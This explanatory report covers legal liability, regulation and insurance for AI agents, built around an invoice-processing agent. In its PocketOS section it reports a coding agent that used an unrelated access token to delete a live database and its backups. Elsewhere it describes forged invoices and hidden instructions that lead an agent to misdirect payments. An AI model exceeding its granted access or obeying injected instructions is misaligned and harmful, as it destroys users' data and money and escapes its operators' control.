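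The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the case is too technical to prove in full. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

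The wholesaler cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss, so a company that loses $40,000 from its business account gets nothing. However, an agent that books visits for a home-care company could create liability, for example if it wrongly cancelled a visit and a patient was injured as a result.

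Small software makers get one concession. If a larger manufacturer builds a small company's software into its own product, the two can agree that the manufacturer won't reclaim compensation from the small company. The injured person can still sue either of them. The concession would help the invoice vendor if a large accounting company built the agent into its own program, but not when the vendor sells directly to customers.

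A second proposal would have covered fault-based claims. According to the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, *AI liability directive*, it would have made it easier to show that an AI system caused harm and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Fault-based claims now generally depend on each country's own law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so the wholesaler's position could differ between France and Germany.

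### US law on agents

Under California's Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the model developer, the invoice vendor and the wholesaler. The law firm Baker Botts calls the section narrow but targeted. It doesn't create a new right to sue or remove a liability cap, and a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

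A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. In 2024 the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The case was small and isn't binding elsewhere, but a business that uses an AI system should expect similar treatment. If the invoice agent gives a supplier false information, the supplier will probably complain to the wholesaler rather than the vendor.

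Software vendors can also face claims directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against older, Black and disabled people. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning a party that acts on their behalf. The judge didn't decide whether the software discriminated. The theory fits hiring better than payments because it relies on anti-discrimination laws, which have no equivalent for a lost $40,000.

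Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design, missing warnings and broken express warranties. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published information about how their systems work and where they fail.

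Honest evidence can be used against the company that publishes it, a problem the RISE Act tries to solve. The invoice vendor's sample report disclosed that forged invoices had fooled the model seven times in 300. A customer's lawyer could quote this to prove that the vendor knew of the danger. The vendor could answer that its account check had blocked all seven payments, but some lawyers would still advise it not to publish. A vendor that never tests has no such report to disclose, although failing to test for a well-known attack could itself be negligent.

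### The EU AI Act

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's heaviest duties, which apply to high-risk uses of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* summarizes them.

| Duties | Apply from | Effect on the invoice vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to help staff understand AI | 2 February 2025 | Applies to the vendor, and to the wholesaler too |
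| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Mostly a matter for the model developer |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Matters if the agent corresponds with suppliers |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | None while the agent only handles invoices |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | None |

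Paying suppliers isn't a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so hardly any of the Act's safety requirements apply to the product. The phrase "EU AI Act compliant" on the vendor's website would therefore be very weak evidence of safety, because a vendor with an unsafe product could truthfully make the same claim.

If the vendor sold a second agent for screening job applicants, it would then need risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight, among other things. Small companies may supply the documentation on a simplified form, which certifiers must accept, and can keep their quality procedures in proportion to their size, but they must still provide the same level of protection. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that the July changes also extended such relief, including adjusted caps on fines, to somewhat larger companies.

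This is a sensible way to help small vendors, because it makes the evidence cheaper without making an unsafe product easier to approve. The Act also requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and technical access it will provide. The developer of the screening agent could use that rule to get information from a much larger model developer, but the developer of an invoice agent could not, because its system is not high-risk.

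### Penalties for false claims

A vendor that invents a test result risks enforcement by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive their customers, including small businesses. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. According to the FTC, the company had built the tool mainly to classify academic writing. Workado agreed to an order that requires it to have and keep reliable evidence for such claims.

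DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 in a similar case. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Workado paid nothing, but a company that breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation.

In both cases the FTC could compare a specific claim with evidence. A dishonest vendor therefore takes a greater legal risk with a specific claim than with a vague one, so the wholesaler has reason to trust specific claims somewhat more.

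The FTC brings only a handful of such cases, so the threat is weak by itself. Suppose a false test result would earn the invoice vendor an extra $50,000 and carry a 5% chance of exposure. Only a penalty above $1 million would deter it, and a vendor with $400,000 in assets can't pay that much. (The FTC can also pursue executives personally, which makes it harder for them to hide behind a poor company.)

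Penalties work better alongside evidence that others can check. In the earlier example, the vendor publishes a test package, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of its 50 customers gets someone to re-run it. A loss of $100,000 would then be enough to deter the lie, because the expected cost of $64,000 is more than the lie would earn. A vendor with $400,000 could cover that loss in full.

The wholesaler can create such a penalty through its contract. Many contracts state that the customer hasn't relied on anything outside the document, which can make claims on the vendor's website hard to enforce. The wholesaler should therefore ask the vendor to attach the test report to the contract and to warrant that it is accurate, includes every run and covers the version on sale. An honest vendor risks very little by agreeing. A vendor that knowingly attached a false report would be committing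 fraud, and the contract's liability cap might not protect it.

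## Insurance as evidence of safety

A vendor with $400,000 can't pay its customers $2 million, but an insurer could. The wholesaler might learn from a vendor's insurance policy that an insurer has promised to pay for certain losses, and that an underwriter, the person who decides whom to insure and at what price, has examined the agent. But some insurers promise to pay without testing anything, and even a thorough examination won't get the wholesaler compensated for a loss that the policy excludes.

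### What a policy pays

Suppose the invoice vendor has $1 million of technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims that a technology company's product or service cost a customer money. The vendor's agent pays $40,000 to a forger. E&O insurance pays only what the vendor legally owes, and the vendor's contract caps that at $12,000, one year's fees. The wholesaler would get the same $12,000 from a $10 million policy. Raising the contract's cap to match the insurance would help the wholesaler more than a bigger policy would.

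The wholesaler usually can't claim from the insurer directly. It has to claim against the vendor, which reports the claim to the insurer. Some customers ask the vendor to add them to the policy as an "additional insured", but this mainly protects them when outsiders sue and rarely pays for their own losses.

All 50 customers also share one policy limit. If each lost $40,000 and no contract cap applied, a $1 million policy would pay them $20,000 each. Many policies deduct the cost of defending the claims from the limit, so $200,000 in lawyers' fees would reduce each payment to $16,000.

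Under a common type of policy, the insurer pays only if the customer makes the claim and the vendor reports it while the policy is in force. If the agent leaked the wholesaler's price list and the wholesaler found out two years later, after the vendor had dropped the policy, the insurer would pay nothing.

Vendors usually prove they are insured with a one-page certificate, which shows the limits and dates but rarely the exclusions. The wholesaler should ask for the policy itself and its endorsements, the added clauses that change what the policy covers.

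### AI exclusions

Most insurance that might cover an agent's mistakes comes from policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports an estimate by AIUC and its co-authors that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be silent. AIUC sells policies that explicitly cover AI, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

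Insurers are now removing some of this coverage. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. CSIS cites a report from April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related losses from company policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. With that clause, the invoice vendor's E&O policy would cover almost nothing the company does. In July ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

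Insurers don't always use their approved exclusions. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own. The general liability exclusions also matter little to the invoice vendor, because those policies cover injuries, damaged property and advertising claims rather than misdirected payments.

Changes to professional liability and E&O policies matter much more. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that found that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven of its product lines. But in November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned insurance brokers that exclusions were spreading and that most of their clients hadn't checked. The law firm Fenwick points out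 that insurers can also narrow coverage through a new definition or application question, so a vendor may not notice the change when it renews its policy.

Cyber insurers have mostly moved toward covering AI. According to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026), leading insurers now confirm that a security failure still counts as one when AI causes it, and that a transfer made on instructions from a deepfake can count as fraud. However, they often set a much lower limit for AI claims, so a company with $5 million of coverage might get only $500,000.

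The wholesaler could also insure its own money. A crime policy, or the fraud section of a cyber policy, can cover stolen funds without proof that the vendor was at fault. Such policies were mostly written for fraud that tricks employees rather than software, so the wholesaler should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers a forged invoice paid by an agent.

### Policies written for AI

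A few companies sell insurance designed for AI.

| Seller | What it insures | Highest known limit | Is it open to the five-person vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Harm caused by agents certified under AIUC-1 | $50 million | Perhaps, once the agent is certified |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million | Perhaps |
| Testudo | Outsiders' claims against companies that use generative AI | About $9 million | Apparently not |
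| Harbor | Losses that remain after it has monitored a company's agents | Not announced | Probably not yet |

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement is decent evidence that somebody outside the company attacked the agents, but very weak evidence of who would get paid, because it doesn't name the insurer, the limit, the price or the exclusions. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* describes the policy as covering the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, which leaves open whether a customer could claim for its own losses.

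ElevenLabs is worth $11 billion, so its policy is weak evidence of what a five-person developer can buy. But ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer got certified in four weeks. A small vendor that builds on a certified platform may therefore have less left to prove, though someone would still have to test the vendor's own scaffold.

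Testudo launched in January 2026. Its first limit was $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*, and FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m* reports the later increase to $9.25 million. Founder Shield's *Generative AI Liability Insurance*, a broker's page for the Testudo policy, lists "Companies selling AI products" among the exclusions. The wholesaler could apply because it uses AI, but the policy pays only for outsiders' claims. It might pay a supplier whose bank details the agent leaked, but it wouldn't replace the wholesaler's own $40,000.

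Harbor launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million from investors. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor lists all the agents a company runs, blocks decisions that break the company's rules, measures each agent again whenever its model, tools or data change, and insures the remaining risk. The repeated measurement would address certificates going out of date when a model changes. Harbor's customers are banks, insurers and other regulated companies.

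None of these announcements gives a price or a minimum company size. Founder Shield's page lists only the factors that affect the price, such as the customer's revenue and what the AI does. A small software company can often buy ordinary E&O insurance for a few thousand dollars a year, so the most realistic choice for the invoice vendor is probably an ordinary policy with a clause confirming that it covers AI. The wholesaler would then have good evidence that someone will pay, up to the contract's cap, but almost no evidence that an expert has looked at the agent.

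Munich Re's aiSure better combines a payout with an examination of the AI system. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for the system, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. For the invoice agent, it might pay if more than five in 1,000 invoices went wrong in a quarter, whoever was at fault. Munich Re has evaluated and insured a mortgage-screening tool this way. A policy is much more convincing evidence of safety when the insurer has tested a specific figure and loses money if it is wrong than when the insurer has only read a questionnaire.

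### The PocketOS deletion

An April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, shows how hard it can be to tell which insurance policy applies. Its founder, Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

A coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the software when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions at the hosting company, Railway. The agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, a Saturday, the rental companies had no record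 of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered everything, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Salangsang's article, published in August, still describes the backups as lost. The difference is large for an insurer, because the loss was mostly several days of disruption and emergency work instead of three months of data.

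Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab lists some that were limited to a single workspace or project, but admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. An insurer that paid PocketOS and then tried to recover the money from Railway would probably face the same dispute.

Neither account mentions insurance. The table shows how common policies would probably have responded.

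| Policy held by PocketOS | Its own recovery costs and lost income | Claims by rental companies | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Perhaps | Perhaps | Nobody broke in |
| Technology E&O | Usually not | Probably | An AI exclusion, or a cap in the customer's contract |
| General liability | No | Probably not | Lost data usually doesn't count as damaged property |
| Crime | No | No | Nobody stole anything |

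The cyber policy would cause the most argument. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that coverage often depends on terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access", but an agent may start with valid credentials. PocketOS could argue that nobody had authorized the agent to use that token, and the insurer could respond that PocketOS had left a working token where the agent could find it. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and under those, authorization might not matter.

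The rental companies' claims fit E&O insurance better, because a product they paid for had stopped working. The invoice vendor should therefore buy E&O insurance first. Its agent could cause the same confusion, since a forged invoice can lead the agent to misuse access the wholesaler gave it.

Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and approvals. Crane published the agent's "confession" listing the rules it had broken, but a model can write a plausible explanation of its behavior that doesn't give the real cause. An insurer would learn more from the record of what the agent read and did than from the confession.

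### Whether premiums reward care

Insurance can also change how careful the vendor is. In the earlier example, a $10,000 precaution cut the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 1.0% to 0.4%, but the vendor had too little money at stake for the precaution to be worth buying. Suppose an insurer covers the whole loss and charges only what it expects to pay out, with nothing added for its own costs or profit.

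| Yearly cost to the vendor | With the precaution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | $10,000 | $0 |
| Premium if the insurer can check | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Total if the insurer can check | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Total if it can't and charges everyone $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

If the insurer can see that the vendor took the precaution, the premium falls by $12,000 and the vendor saves a net $2,000. Fortune reported in 2025 that AIUC planned to set premiums that reflect how safe a system is.

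If the insurer can't check whether the vendor takes the precaution, the vendor saves $10,000 by skipping it. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. An uninsured vendor with $400,000 would gain $2,400 a year from the precaution, while a fully insured one gains nothing if its insurer can't check. Insurance can therefore make a vendor slightly less careful.

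Insurers often reduce moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays itself. A deductible doesn't work here because even one of $400,000, which is everything the vendor has, would only restore the $2,400 incentive.

The insurer's check also has to be fairly reliable. If a precaution costs $10,000 and the vendor loses $12,000 whenever the insurer notices it is missing, the vendor will pay for the precaution only if the insurer notices more than five times in six.

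An insurer can threaten to refuse claims from vendors that lie on the application. In 2022 Travelers sued a manufacturer, International Control Services, for allegedly misstating its use of multifactor authentication (a login that needs more than a password), and the two agreed to cancel the policy. The threat is weak against a vendor with few assets. Lying about the precaution saves the invoice vendor $10,000 a year and exposes it to a 1% chance of losing $400,000, an average loss of $4,000. If the insurer refuses to pay, the customers also lose the money they were counting on.

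The vendor probably wouldn't choose to buy this insurance, as Shavell's model predicts for a company with few assets. It would pay $18,000 a year if it took care and bought the policy, but it expects to pay only $4,000 if it does neither. Customers would have to require the policy and cover its cost, which comes to $360 each.

How much the wholesaler should infer from the policy depends on what the insurer checked. Suppose again that 60% of vendors are sound. If an insurer relies on a form and accepts 95% of sound vendors and 85% of unsound ones, a policy raises the probability that a vendor is sound only to 63%. If the insurer tests agents itself and accepts 90% of sound vendors and 30% of unsound ones, the probability rises to 82%.

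The premium can be more informative than the fact that a vendor is insured, because an insurer may accept a bad risk at a high price. The wholesaler could ask what the vendor pays for each $1 million of coverage. A low premium doesn't prove safety, since insurers also cut prices to win customers, but a vendor that pays three times as much as similar companies should be able to explain why.

### What happened in cyber insurance

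Cyber insurance has existed since the late 1990s, so there is some evidence on whether insurers check a company's security. In 2019, Romanosky and colleagues published a study of cyber policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators. The application forms mostly covered how much sensitive data a company held, with little about its technical systems. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price on a company's revenue or assets. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted it for specific security measures, so a careful company would often have received little or no discount.

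According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff similarly concluded in 2025 that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

CSIS says in one place that underwriters' demands determined companies' security practices, and in another that cyber insurers priced risk without making companies reduce it. These claims seem to conflict, but both could be true at different times. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require measures such as multifactor authentication.

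Questionnaires have some value too. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers with their later claims and found that some answers predicted who would have an incident, including those about whether a company had configured its computers securely. But it took years of claims to find out which questions were predictive.

Insurers of agents could do better, because an agent is easier to test than a company's whole network. An underwriter could send the invoice agent 300 forged invoices before setting the price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using such test scores in pricing. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) would start with what the agent is allowed to do, since a model that drafts text creates much less risk than the same model connected to a payment system. On that view, the wholesaler's own bank limits should lower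 the premium, although the vendor's insurer may never hear about them.

Underwriters don't yet seem able to assess AI risk well. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys differed in both respondents and questions, so the gap is suggestive at most. The organizers of another Lloyd's survey, quoted by CSIS, warned that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI.

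### Too few losses to learn from

Even a diligent insurer would struggle to set the right price. To tell vendors with a 1.0% yearly chance of a loss from those with a 0.4% chance, it might need 1,000 vendor-years of data on each group. It would expect about ten losses from the first group and four from the second. With 100 vendors in each group, collecting that data would take ten years, during which the agents and the attacks on them would change many times.

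CSIS lists past losses ranging from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. These cases have so little in common that their average would be meaningless for an invoice agent. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li adds that agents leave thin records and don't behave the same way each time, so an insurer may not learn much even from a loss it has paid for.

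Cyber insurers had little data at first, so they imagined scenarios and kept coverage limits low. An insurer could do the same for agents, but its prices would then mostly reflect judgment. For a wholesaler comparing two vendors, a small difference in premiums would be weak evidence that one is safer.

### One failure at many vendors

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 500 careful vendors for $2 million each and charges each one $8,000 a year, for a total of $4 million. It expects two losses a year, which would use up all the premiums. If the losses are independent, the chance of eight or more in one year is about one in 1,000.

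But according to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers. If 150 of the 500 vendors rent the same model, and an update causes it to follow instructions hidden in invoices, all 150 could file claims in the same month. The insurer would then owe $300 million, equal to 75 years of premiums. Insurers normally pass part of such a risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but the reinsurers' other customers depend on the same three providers.

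Even without the liability caps in its contracts, the model's developer might not have enough insurance to cover the shortfall. CSIS cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had about $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, which this one event would exhaust.

Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at model providers. Salangsang reports that some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers at once. These exclusions keep insurers solvent, but they leave uncovered the kind of failure that could hit all 50 of the invoice vendor's customers on the same day.

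It could also be hard to tell where such an exclusion applies. If the update fooled the model at all 150 vendors but only 40 lacked an account check, the insurer could blame the model, while those 40 vendors could blame their own scaffolds, which the policy covers. Before relying on the policy, the wholesaler should ask the vendor's insurer whether it would treat such a failure as the model's or the scaffold's.
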